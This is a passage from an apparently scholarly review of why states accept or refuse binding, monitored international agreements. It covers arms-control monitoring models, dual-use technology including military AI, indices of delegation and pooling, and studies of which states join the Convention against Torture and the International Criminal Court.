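Here S is what the deal saves the two states together, λ is the chance that an investment in arms succeeds, τ is the chance that A spots an investment that fails, and k is the cost of an investment. W is what B can expect once it has armed, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period compared with this one. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

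Suppose the disputed good is worth 1 a year and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. If the deal collapses, A gets 5 and B gets 3, so the deal saves 2. Arming costs B 0.2 a year and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and success would raise what B gets after a collapse from 3 to 8. A year of cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 − 0.2, or 1.15, to B. If A detects a failed attempt with probability τ, the expected loss from the deal collapsing is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) × 2, which reaches 1.15 when τ is about 0.48. To deter B, A must therefore detect about half of failed attempts.

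A must also prefer the deal to attacking B with what it has learned from the inspections. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 3.85 to it in this example. The deal must give each state at least what it could get by breaking it, and there is only 10 to share. This is possible only if A expects no more than about 5.7 from a conflict with an inspected B.

| Monitoring | Chance that A spots a failed attempt | What A expects from a conflict | Result |
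|---|---|---|---|
| A's own intelligence | 30% | 5 | B would cheat, so no deal |
| Inspectors at a few factory gates | 65% | 5.3 | Deal |
| Inspectors anywhere at any time | 95% | 6.5 | A would attack, so no deal |

If A's gains from inspection are B's losses, inspection lowers B's prospects without arms from 3 to 2.7. B then has more to gain by arming, so the detection rate that A needs in the middle row rises to about 55 per cent. Inspection at the gates still works, but if it had revealed as much as inspection everywhere, the two states would have had no workable arrangement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Their online appendix shows that the main results hold when both states can arm.

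In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring has no effect on A's prospects in a conflict, no matter how quickly B could arm or how decisive the weapon is. Perfect monitoring would then leave A no worse off militarily than having no deal, and both sides would save money. This is a serious problem for the argument from survival, because danger makes closer monitoring necessary but does not by itself make it unacceptable.

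In Coe and Vaynman's model, B objects only to what A might do with the information. The model does not include a government's dislike of foreign inspectors on principle, so their explanation overlaps with sovereignty costs but is not the same.

### The cases behind the model

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

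By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to fear for the regime's survival. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. In captured recordings, his officials discussed this risk. Washington mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

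Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence about Iraq's motives is strong, but this conclusion also depends on what Washington wanted. A government trying to overthrow Saddam might not have been satisfied with proof that he had disarmed.

The interwar powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but could not agree on aircraft or armies. Britain refused the inspections that limits on these would have required, partly because they would have shown France how poorly prepared British forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers were worried about looking weak to an ally, which is different from worrying about self-government. Coe and Vaynman compare a failed and a successful Cold War attempt to limit long-range missiles,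 and two rounds of talks on intermediate-range ones. The superpowers reached agreement when satellites could check compliance or when negotiators found less revealing inspections.

All three settings involve arms, so they can show that exposure blocked some agreements, but not that security agreements require states to give up more control than trade or environmental agreements do.

### How dual use changes the bargain

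Vaynman and Volpe replace the label "dual use" with two measurements. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost per unit.

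Low distinguishability means states need more monitoring to detect cheating. High integration means the same amount of monitoring reveals more about other things. When both occur, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which almost no agreement is possible.

They tested this on 24 weapon technologies, and split some of them by period, which produced 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Examples | Episodes and outcomes |
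|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | 2, both with agreements |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow, at least in the armed forces | Nuclear and chemical technology | 6, of which 3 had agreements |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | 16, all with some agreement, though victors imposed 3 on defeated states |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 | 5, of which 1 had an agreement, without verification |

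States mostly avoided or restricted inspection of widely used technologies such as warships. Eight episodes involving these technologies had agreements with no cooperative monitoring, and seven had limited inspections. By contrast, governments accepted intrusive inspection of their nuclear reactors and fuel plants, which Vaynman and Volpe explain by nuclear technology's isolation from other military activity.

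Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. The result is impressive, but they coded the technologies and judged the support themselves, and some judgements are debatable. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement emerged, although they list no attempt to reach one. They treat early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, which also have no agreements, as neutral because other factors made limits unattractive.

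The cases in the dead zone have another possible explanation. When military and civilian uses look alike and the economy depends on both, a limit is likely to sacrifice civilian benefits. A government might refuse the limit because of that loss, which is a cost of compliance, even if inspectors learned nothing. Satellites are a better test because the technology changed categories. The superpowers agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, but after military and civilian spacecraft became harder to tell apart, they failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons.

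Vaynman and Volpe predict that artificial intelligence will fall into the dead zone. An inspector would need to see inside a system to learn whether it was military, and states would fear that such access would expose their other forces and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use AI instead of which AI systems they possess, even though other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast is about military AI systems, so it does not settle the prospects for a compute cap, a limit on the computing power used to train an AI system.

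### Why danger may favour binding limits

Shared danger also raises the benefit of an agreement. In the hypothetical choice between a pledge, a treaty without a court and a treaty with one, the net benefits were 3, 4 and 2. If danger doubles every benefit and every cost, they become 6, 8 and 4, and the government still chooses the treaty without a court. Security concerns push states towards pledges only if they raise the cost of lost control faster than the value of a reliable promise.

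It may also make halfway arrangements less useful. An unverified promise about a decisive weapon may be worth almost nothing, while a neighbour's unverified promise about cod is still worth something. If only an inspected treaty is useful, and its benefit is 18 after the doubling, a government will sign at a cost of 14 and refuse at a cost of 20. On security, states should then either refuse outright or sign treaties far more intrusive than those on most other subjects. The exception is weapons that satellites can count, because states can make a useful agreement about them without inspectors.

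Nuclear inspection fits this argument fairly well. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also recognized that inspection would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, writes that legally binding, verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse, but that America also survived through "a good deal of luck".

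Other scholars attribute refusals to causes that have little to do with control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. A government seeking advantage will reject limits that favour the other side, however mild the inspections. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should want to achieve it at the lowest cost. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, first asks why adversaries negotiate at all and treats verification as a later question.

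The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, blames hostile governments that will not limit weapons they consider essential to their aims. It adds that Washington is reluctant to act when they cheat. Coe and Vaynman answer the first point by arguing that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The second is harder for them to answer, because in their model one state punishes the other once it detects cheating. If a government knows about a violation and does nothing, better monitoring won't save the agreement.

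### What evidence would support or undermine the claim

The following observations would help to separate sovereignty costs from these other explanations.

- Security agreements should hand less authority to outsiders than agreements on trade or the environment that ask for comparable changes in behaviour. Similar levels of delegation would count against the claim, though a study limited to signed agreements would miss the refusals.
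- If the binding form is itself the obstacle, governments should prefer a pledge to a treaty even when the limits are the same and satellites can verify both. If they sign the treaty readily, their earlier objection was probably to inspection.
- Safer inspection should bring agreement if exposure is the obstacle. Negotiators can test this with sensors that reveal only a violation, or with a neutral inspectorate that reports nothing else. A government that still refuses either objects to outside authority in general or wants to keep the weapon.
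- A technology should become harder to regulate as its military and civilian forms converge, and easier as they separate. The rocket case bears on this, but the evidence is disputed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile agreements of the 1970s, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to growing differences between missiles and space launchers.
- Rivals with open societies should reach agreements more often than rivals with closed ones, because each already knows more about the other. Coe and Vaynman propose this as a test for later research.
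- Internal records should show officials worrying about who would decide, interpret or enter. If they write mainly about falling behind a rival or losing a useful weapon, while their ministers talk about sovereignty in public, the public explanation is weak evidence.
- If danger raises the benefits of binding limits about as much as their costs, security should produce many refusals and also some of the most intrusive treaties in force. A steady preference for pledges, even when rivals agree on the danger and could verify a limit safely, would support the claim that control costs more in security than elsewhere.

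## Studies that score agreements for loss of national control

Several political scientists have tried to use the wording of agreements to measure how much control states give up. They write questions, such as whether an agreement creates a court or lets a majority overrule a member, and trained readers answer them for dozens or hundreds of texts. The researchers combine the answers into a score, which lets them compare agreements on different subjects, such as coffee and arms control.

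Scoring agreements for loss of national control avoids the circular reasoning of inferring a high sovereignty cost from a state's refusal to join, then using that cost to explain the refusal. But each scale counts different things, so an agreement can score as intrusive on one and mild on another.

### Ten questions about human rights institutions

Andrew Moravcsik argued that insecure democracies accept outside courts to bind their successors. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse tested a version of this argument in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization* (2013), building what they believed was the first index of the sovereignty costs of joining a human rights institution. They scored 57 international organizations and 36 United Nations treaties from 1945 to 2000. Each organization or treaty gets one point for every "yes" to ten questions, which they grouped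 under precision, delegation and obligation.

Three of their examples show how the scoring works: the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the League of Arab States.

| Question | CEDAW | OSCE | Arab League |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is human rights its only subject? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it have a body for human rights? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
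| Do its rules cite specific human rights law? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it require or publish formal reports? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it hold annual meetings on human rights? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Can it call special meetings? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it formally consult non-governmental organizations? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does it have a way to enforce the rules, such as expulsion or a court? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Must a state respect human rights before it can join? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
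| Must a state be a democracy before it can join? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Hafner-Burton and colleagues then added up the scores of all the institutions that each of 173 countries joined in each year. They compared countries that had moved towards democracy in the previous five years with stable democracies, stable autocracies and the rest. Democratizing countries were no more likely than others to join some human rights institution in a given year, but the ones they joined scored higher. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that the scores were roughly double. However, the published coefficient of 0.293 by itself corresponds to an increase of only about a third in a model of this kind, so the smaller figure is safer.

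The result held without members of the European Union and after controlling for national wealth, foreign aid and each country's record of repression. Democratization raised the sovereignty costs that states accepted by an estimated 70 per cent or more for organizations and about 30 per cent for treaties, though the treaty result was significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. The findings therefore support Moravcsik's argument, but less strongly where a state simply ratifies a text.

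Countries involved in more military disputes accepted human rights institutions with lower scores for loss of control, which fits the idea that governments guard their discretion more closely when they feel threatened. The finding does not cover arms agreements.

Adding up scores may mostly count how many organizations a country joined, since the correlation between that number and the summed score was 0.93. However, repeating the analysis with the average and the highest score for each year instead of the sum barely changed the results.

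The weights are harder to defend, because every "yes" counts the same. If Norland and its neighbours scored fishing agreements this way, an annual meeting, a right to call special sessions and a seat for environmental groups would add three points in total, while a court that could rule against Norland would add one. Few fisheries ministers would consider those three features a greater loss of control than the court. Hafner-Burton and colleagues call the index a first cut and accept that a feature that tends to raise sovereignty costs may not do so in every case.

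None of the ten questions covers whether the commitment is legally binding. The OSCE grew out of the non-binding Helsinki Final Act, but it scores higher than a convention that states have ratified. The scale measures how far an institution reaches into a member's affairs. That reach is a large part of sovereignty costs, but the scores can't show whether states avoid making agreements binding.

### Secretariats and lost vetoes

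Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored delegation and pooling separately for 72 organizations as they stood in 2010. Their delegation score depends on whether the general secretariat, the permanent staff that runs an organization from day to day, can take the initiative in nine matters, including drafting the budget, proposing policy and starting action against a member that hasn't paid.

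Pooling covers six kinds of decision, including policy, the budget, the admission and suspension of members, and changes to the founding rules. An organization scores highest on a decision if a majority can take it, it binds every member, and no member has to ratify it at home. A fishing commission that set Norland's quota by majority vote would score low if Norland's parliament could then reject the quota. Hooghe and Marks converted both totals to a scale from 0 to 1.

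The two scores are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety and pollution rules for shipping, decides by simple majority in its main bodies but gives its staff little power. In the Andean Community, a group of South American states, the staff can take a member to court, but the governments keep their vetoes. A single figure for "lost sovereignty" would give these two organizations similar scores even though their members gave up different things.

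Hooghe and Marks found that organizations with more members tended to have more delegation and more pooling, while those that dealt with more subjects had more delegation but less pooling. An organization with one task typically drops unanimity in three or four of the six kinds of decision, while one that covers twenty policy areas keeps it in all but one. Hooghe and Marks attribute the lower pooling to domestic politics. The more subjects an organization handles, the harder it is for a government to foresee which vote will anger its own citizens, so it keeps its veto.

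In 1965 President de Gaulle brought European Community business to a standstill because he feared that majority voting would isolate France on farm policy. Two decades later, Margaret Thatcher's government studied what Britain might lose through majority voting and concluded that the greatest dangers were in social and environmental policy. It accepted more majority voting anyway because it thought vetoes on market reform would do more harm. It weighed the loss of control against a benefit, much as Abbott and Snidal's theory predicts.

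No secretariat in any of the 72 organizations takes the final decision on policy, the budget, appointments or membership. This supports Guzman and Landsidle's conclusion that states have delegated very little real power. But the 2014 scores leave out courts and arbitration, which Hooghe and Marks thought needed separate treatment. Abbott and Snidal's argument about unforeseen costs fits those bodies best. A later scheme for measuring delegation and pooling, set out in *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017), adds them. It covers 76 organizations from 1950 to 2010, 27 of which still had no third party to settle disputes in 2010.

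The two large security organizations in the 2014 data, NATO and the OSCE, both score 0.28 on delegation and 0 on pooling. The delegation score is about two and a half points out of nine for the staff, and the pooling score means that members keep their veto. These scores are not strong evidence that states hold on to control more in security than in other areas. Other bodies with exactly the same scores include Benelux, the Southern African Customs Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council, which do much of their work on trade and economic integration.

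### Money, staff and votes

An organization's written powers matter less if it lacks the means to use them. Researchers can therefore also measure delegation by the services an organization performs for states, such as monitoring or punishing breaches, and by its money, staff and independence.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In the 1990s the agency drew up a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but the treaty's text did not change, so a score based only on the treaty would show the same loss of control in 1970 and 2000. The agency can also stop its technical assistance to a state that breaks the rules, without any other government having to act. However, voluntary contributions from governments routinely equal a tenth or more of its regular budget,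 which may give the donors some influence over it.

Staffing can also change the sovereignty cost. The first United Nations inspectorate in Iraq relied heavily on experts lent by governments, which gave it more skilled people than it could easily have hired but made the inspectors less independent of the states that sent them. Iraq's fear of the inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman described, had much to do with whom they might be working for, and that can't be determined from their formal powers.

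A single score for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) describes the position of most members fairly well but that of the United States badly. Hooghe and Marks found that the IMF and the World Bank pool more authority than any other organizations in their data. But votes at the IMF depend on each member's financial quota. In late 2008 the United States held 16.77 per cent of the votes, and amendments, changes in quotas, and the admission or expulsion of members needed 85 per cent. It could therefore block any of these alone, while nearly every other member could be outvoted. Hooghe and Marks also note that the IMF's lending decisions, which can destabilize a government, mainly affect the countries that borrow, not those whose votes decide.

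### A random sample of treaties

To find out whether security is special, researchers need agreements on several subjects, scored in the same way, and not just human rights institutions and large organizations. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos built such a collection by drawing agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, where states register their treaties. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes the collection in detail.

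Koremenos's coders train for nine months and answer more than 500 questions about each agreement, including how it settles disputes, who monitors compliance and how a party can leave. At least two coders read every agreement independently, and they typically disagree on about 15 questions, or 4 per cent. A separate group decides what problem each agreement was meant to solve, for example whether the parties would be tempted to cheat or whether a government wanted to bind its successors. Koremenos kept the two groups apart so that coders who saw a court in the text wouldn't infer that the parties had a dispute that needed one.

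*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) found that almost half of the agreements it examined delegate something to a third party, most often the settlement of disputes. Guzman and Landsidle would probably reply that most of these grants are narrow, and a count of clauses doesn't measure how much authority each one transfers. Delegation was no less common in agreements that a superpower had signed. That doesn't fit easily with Abbott and Snidal's expectation that strong states resist hard law, although a superpower may have stayed out of the agreements it disliked.

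### Are security treaties softer?

In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) found that 77 of 234 agreements contain a formal provision for punishing a party that breaks them. Security agreements have such provisions much less often than economic or human rights agreements, but about twice as often as environmental ones.

The raw shares mix agreements that face different problems. Koremenos therefore estimated how whether an agreement has a punishment clause depends on its subject, the number of parties and the problem the states wanted to solve. The last column of the table applies her estimates to an agreement among three or more states where the only problem is that each would gain by cheating.

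| Subject | Agreements | With a punishment clause | Estimated chance of a clause when states are tempted to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) | 80% |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) | 53% |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) | 46% |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) | 13% |

The gap between security and human rights agreements in their use of punishment clauses nearly disappears when the agreements face the same problem, and the remaining difference is well within the margin of error. Much of the raw difference arises because the two kinds of agreement address different problems. Governments that want to bind their successors ask for punishment clauses, and security agreements rarely serve that purpose. In the 145 agreements that Koremenos had coded by 2009, none of the 25 security agreements had this aim, compared with about a third of the economic ones.

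Security agreements still score well below economic ones, as the sceptics would predict. But the economic agreements in this sample cover money, finance, investment and farm commodities, and many are investment treaties, which often let a foreign firm take the host government to arbitration. Koremenos also suggests a reason for the gap that is unrelated to guarding control. Members of the international coffee agreements had a market interest in punishing cheats. Punishing a state over security or human rights is a burden on whoever does it, so governments have less reason to write down a threat that nobody will want to carry out. This is close to Guzman's account of why sanctions between states destroy value.

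The figure for security agreements depends on a broad definition of punishment. Koremenos counts a right to complain to the United Nations Security Council as a punishment clause, and names several disarmament treaties with this right, including the 1972 ban on biological weapons and the bans on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed and altering the environment as a weapon of war. If all three are among the eight security agreements with a punishment clause, as their subjects suggest, at most five of the 47 security agreements (about 11 per cent) contain anything stronger. The Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so this kind of clause takes away almost none of their control.

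Other features also suggest tighter national control in security. Only 28 per cent of the security agreements coded by 2009 gave any procedural role to an actor other than a state, compared with 38 per cent in economics, 44 per cent in the environment and 74 per cent in human rights. The security agreements that did so always chose an existing intergovernmental organization, never private firms, individuals or campaign groups. States had also entered reservations to three of the 25 security agreements and to none of the economic or environmental ones, though they did so more often in human rights than in security.

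The same agreements can be very demanding in other respects. Koremenos points to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which contain many detailed verification rules. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, these treaties are high on obligation and precision but low on delegation, because the two governments inspect each other and no court interprets the text. Calling them soft would be misleading. On this evidence, states avoid third parties in security agreements more consistently than they avoid binding promises.

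Even that conclusion needs a caveat, because the sample leaves out much of the intrusive inspection that states have accepted. Koremenos excludes agreements between a single state and an international organization, which are the largest group she drops. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept nuclear inspectors through such an agreement with the IAEA.

### Pledges and informal bodies

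Koremenos's sample includes only agreements on the United Nations register, so it can show which kinds of treaties states write but not how often they choose a nonbinding pledge instead. The method therefore excludes the Helsinki Final Act, one of the best-known security accords of the Cold War.

Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal drew attention to standing bodies that governments set up without a treaty, which they call informal intergovernmental organizations. The most widely used dataset of international organizations, from the Correlates of War project, covers more than 600 organizations but is meant to include only those created by treaty. Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, compiled membership records for 217 informal organizations between 1815 and 2010 and estimate that informal organizations make up about a third of all international organizations in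 operation. They also found as many as 30 informal bodies that the older dataset had wrongly recorded as formal. When they repeated three published studies with the new records, some of the findings changed.

One third is a large share, but it covers all subjects together. Governments use informal bodies for security, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, and for economic policy, such as the Group of Seven. Unless researchers compare the formal and informal shares within each subject, they can't use the figure to show that security pushes states towards pledges.

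A state's choice of an informal body doesn't show that sovereignty costs explain the decision. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, describes the argument that states pick informal bodies because these solve certain problems better, and that such bodies have multiplied because deeper interdependence has created more of those problems. A government could choose an informal body for that reason without worrying about its autonomy.

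### One convention on two scales

CEDAW scores 6 out of 10 on the scale of Hafner-Burton and colleagues, three times the Arab League's score, but zero on Koremenos's measure because it has no punishment clause. The convention has a committee that meets regularly, receives reports from governments and hears from campaign groups, and each of these features raises its score on the ten-question scale. Koremenos's measure covers only the power to expel or penalize members, which the committee lacks.

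A government deciding whether to join would want to know that it would have to explain itself to foreign experts every few years, and that it could ignore their advice without any formal penalty. Whether this is a high sovereignty cost depends on what the government fears. A government worried about embarrassment at home might find the experts' reports more troubling than a sanction nobody would impose.

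Koremenos estimated an 81 per cent chance that the convention would have a punishment clause, given the problems it deals with, but it has none. She borrows an explanation from Beth Simmons, who studied how human rights treaties work inside countries. Local groups and courts can use a government's promise against it, so other states have less need to threaten punishment. Dissidents used the Helsinki Final Act against their governments in this way. Scores based on a treaty's courts and sanctions will miss this loss of control, which comes from a state's own citizens.

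The scales also differ on the European Convention on Human Rights. Koremenos lists it among the agreements without a formal punishment clause. Hafner-Burton and colleagues treat the Council of Europe, whose court enforces the convention, as one of the bodies with the most power over their members. A court judgment against a government is a serious loss of control by almost any definition, even though it isn't a punishment in Koremenos's sense.

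Researchers can get different answers from the same data depending on how they combine it. Koremenos tested whether agreements that spell everything out have less need of courts. She measured each agreement's completeness by adding up its precision, its length, the simplicity of its problem, whether it had annexes and whether it cited other agreements. This total had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the use of courts or arbitrators. When she instead combined the components using factor analysis, a statistical method that gives most weight to what they have in common, the correlation was −0.45. Hooghe and Marks's simple totals and factor scores agreed almost perfectly, probably because the items on their lists are more alike than Koremenos's.

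### Rules on paper and in practice

These studies mostly score agreements on their formal rules. Koremenos relies on the text because nobody could establish what the negotiators of hundreds of obscure agreements intended. Hooghe and Marks check whether states set up the institutions that the rules describe, but they don't score purely informal practices.

Formal rules can make the loss of control look larger than it is. The European Union's treaties allow majority votes on many subjects, but Hooghe and Marks cite Mareike Kleine's finding that governments often soften the effect when a vote would cause one of them serious trouble at home. Hafner-Burton and colleagues give a point for membership conditions whether or not anyone enforces them.

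Formal rules can also understate the loss of control. Koremenos uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty as her main example of a punishment left out on purpose. The text contains no sanctions, but she argues that the parties understood from the start that a state caught building a bomb might face them. If she is right, governments that joined gave up more control than the text shows, and a low score for the treaty reflects careful drafting.

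Some texts don't fit the categories. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* describes how coders flag a score as doubtful when information is thin, an organization falls between two answers, experts disagree or documents contradict each other. Readers can then see which scores to trust less, although an average over 76 organizations won't show the flags.

### The treaties nobody signed

These scales score only signed agreements, so they omit the treaties that states never concluded because they would have lost too much control, and better coding can't correct this.

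Scoring only signed agreements can hide the effect of sovereignty costs. Suppose states face 100 security problems, 60 of which can be solved only with an outside body that punishes cheating. Governments accept such a body in 10 cases, reach no agreement in the other 50, and settle the remaining 40 problems with simpler treaties. A coder would find 50 signed agreements, 10 of them (20 per cent) with a punishment clause. Now suppose that in another subject only 20 of 100 problems need punishment, and governments sign agreements on all 100. The coder would again find 20 per cent, although sovereignty costs prevented half the possible agreements in security and none in the other subject.

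There is some sign of this in the real data. Among the agreements that Koremenos had coded by 2009, the parties would have been strongly tempted to cheat in 24 per cent of security agreements, 29 per cent of economic agreements and 30 per cent of human rights agreements. One would expect the security figure to be the highest, since cheating is supposed to be the central danger in arms control. The difference could be chance, because there were only 25 security agreements. It would also arise if states seldom signed agreements on the weapons that most tempted them to cheat.

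Koremenos's search for missing clauses partly solves the problem. She estimates which agreements ought to have a punishment clause, then identifies those that states signed without one. She found 14, of which seven concern human rights and only one, the Treaty on Collective Security, is a security agreement. Security agreements could still be soft as a group, because her estimates include a separate allowance for each subject. If states generally leave punishment out of security treaties, the allowance accounts for that, and no individual treaty looks unusual.

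Her method also starts with a signed text. To count the 50 abandoned agreements in the example, researchers would need a list of proposals that includes failed ones and records the terms on offer when talks broke down. Vaynman and Volpe's list of weapon technologies comes closer, since it includes some technologies that no agreement covers.

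## Studies of which states join binding agreements

When a treaty is open to all states, researchers can compare those that join with those that stay out, which they can't do by coding treaty texts alone. They pick a trait that should give a state more to lose by joining, such as a record of torture or a recent civil war, and check whether states with that trait stay out.

These traits mostly measure the cost of compliance. The most useful comparisons for studying sovereignty costs are between agreements that require the same conduct but differ in whether outsiders can rule on that conduct.

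### The chance of having to keep the promise

Afghanistan, Colombia and Mexico had all joined the United Nations Convention against Torture by 1987, although their governments regularly tortured people. Belgium and Iceland, with much better records, did not join until the second half of the 1990s. In *The Cost of Commitment*, Hathaway (2003) tried to explain such cases with data on 166 countries over forty years.

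She argued that a government considers both how much a treaty would require it to change and how likely it is to be made to change. International bodies rarely enforce human rights treaties, so that likelihood depends on courts, journalists and campaigners at home. Suppose full compliance would cost a democracy 10 units and its courts and press make compliance 80 per cent likely. Its expected cost is 8. A dictatorship with a far worse record might lose 50 by complying, but if its chance of being forced to comply is 5 per cent, its expected cost is only 2.5. A bad record should therefore deter democracies more than dictatorships.

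The Convention against Torture allows a useful test because states can join it without accepting Article 22, which lets individuals complain to an international committee. The table gives the share of years in which countries of each type belonged to the convention and had accepted Article 22.

| Type of country | Joined the convention | Accepted complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Non-democracies, less torture | 24% | 4% |
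| Non-democracies, more torture | 40% | 6% |
| Democracies, less torture | 57% | 40% |
| Democracies, more torture | 62% | 6% |

Among non-democracies, the worse torturers joined the convention more often. Among democracies, torture made little difference to membership, but those with better records had accepted complaints under Article 22 in about 70 per cent of their years as members, compared with about 10 per cent for those with worse records. Both groups were bound by the same ban on torture, so the governments with worse records were avoiding the outside body that hears complaints.

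This is good evidence that delegation deters some states, but it doesn't show that they objected to outside authority on principle. A government with such an objection would refuse Article 22 whatever its record. Among the convention's members, democracies with worse records refused far more often than those with better ones, which suggests that many feared losing cases. Non-democracies mostly refused whatever their record, so an objection on principle could explain their refusals.

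The number of cases that a body hears also matters to states deciding whether to accept its oversight. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main United Nations treaty on those rights, has an optional complaints procedure too. Democracies with worse records on fair trials accepted it about as often as those with better records (65 per cent against 61). Hathaway suggests that the procedure threatened few governments because it was slow and seldom used. It received 873 complaints between 1977 and 1999 from countries with a combined population of more than a billion.

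Her theory predicted that democracies with worse torture records would also avoid the convention itself, but they didn't. She points out that 78 per cent of the observations for these democracies came from regimes less than ten years old, compared with 31 per cent for democracies with better records, and that new regimes may want to bind their successors. This explanation is plausible, but she offered it after seeing the result.

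Her figures also don't control for wealth, region or anything else that might affect both torture and membership. She counts each member country once for every year of membership, which gives early joiners more weight, and some of the torture ratings date from after a country joined. She calls the evidence preliminary.

### Unexpected costs and deliberate breaches

Goodliffe and Hawkins (2006), in *Explaining Commitment*, also studied the Convention against Torture, but divided the cost of joining into policy change, unintended consequences and lost flexibility. Policy change is a cost of compliance. The other two are closer to sovereignty costs, since a government that joins can't be sure how others will use its promise and gives up some freedom to respond to later events. They found that all three, along with international norms, helped explain when states joined. They found no sign that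 governments joined to protect a fragile democracy.

Chile's ratification of the Convention against Torture in 1988, while General Augusto Pinochet still ruled, had a large unintended consequence. In 1999 Britain's highest court relied on the convention when it held that Pinochet, then under arrest in England, had no immunity from extradition for torture committed after the treaty bound the countries concerned.

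Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, treat joining a treaty and breaking it as linked choices, and regard domestic courts as the main enforcers. A government that plans to keep using repression risks little by joining if its courts are weak, and much more if they are strong.

*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2011) models a dictatorship that signs the convention and then deliberately violates it to show its opponents that it will accept the consequences of repression to stay in power. In the model, the signal works only if breaking the treaty has bad consequences for the regime. A torturing state might therefore join because the promise has some force, whereas in Hathaway's account it joins because the promise has almost none.

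### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Members can't accept its jurisdiction case by case, and its prosecutor can open investigations without a government's request. But the court must leave a case to national authorities unless they are unwilling or unable to pursue it.

Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, asked why so many states joined the court. They followed 189 countries from 1998 to 2007 and estimated how quickly democracies and non-democracies, with and without a recent civil war, ratified its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. They counted a country as having had a recent civil war if fighting killed at least 25 people in any year from 1990 to 1997. Their main comparison gives each group's ratification rate relative to that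 of non-democracies without a recent civil war, which is set at 1.

| Type of country | No recent civil war | Recent civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 12.64 | 0.37 |
| Non-democracies | 1 | 2.83 |

The figure for peaceful democracies is uncertain because Simmons and Danner also give it as 2.6 in their text, but these states clearly joined faster than peaceful non-democracies. Surprisingly, non-democracies with a recent civil war joined almost three times as fast as peaceful ones, while democracies with a recent civil war joined far more slowly than peaceful democracies.

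Simmons and Danner explain which states joined the International Criminal Court by what each government could gain. After a civil war, a dictatorship can't easily persuade its opponents that it won't commit atrocities again, because they don't trust its courts to punish officials. Exposing its own leaders to prosecution abroad makes the promise more believable. A democracy with a similar history can hold officials to account at home, so it would give up control for little in return. Peaceful democracies don't expect their citizens to be tried by the court, so they risk little by joining.

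Simmons and Danner also tested whether governments joined to prosecute rebels. If so, those fighting an ongoing war should have been more eager to join, but Simmons and Danner found no such pattern. They found little evidence that leaders were trying to bind their successors, since unstable regimes with a recent war were no quicker to join than stable ones.

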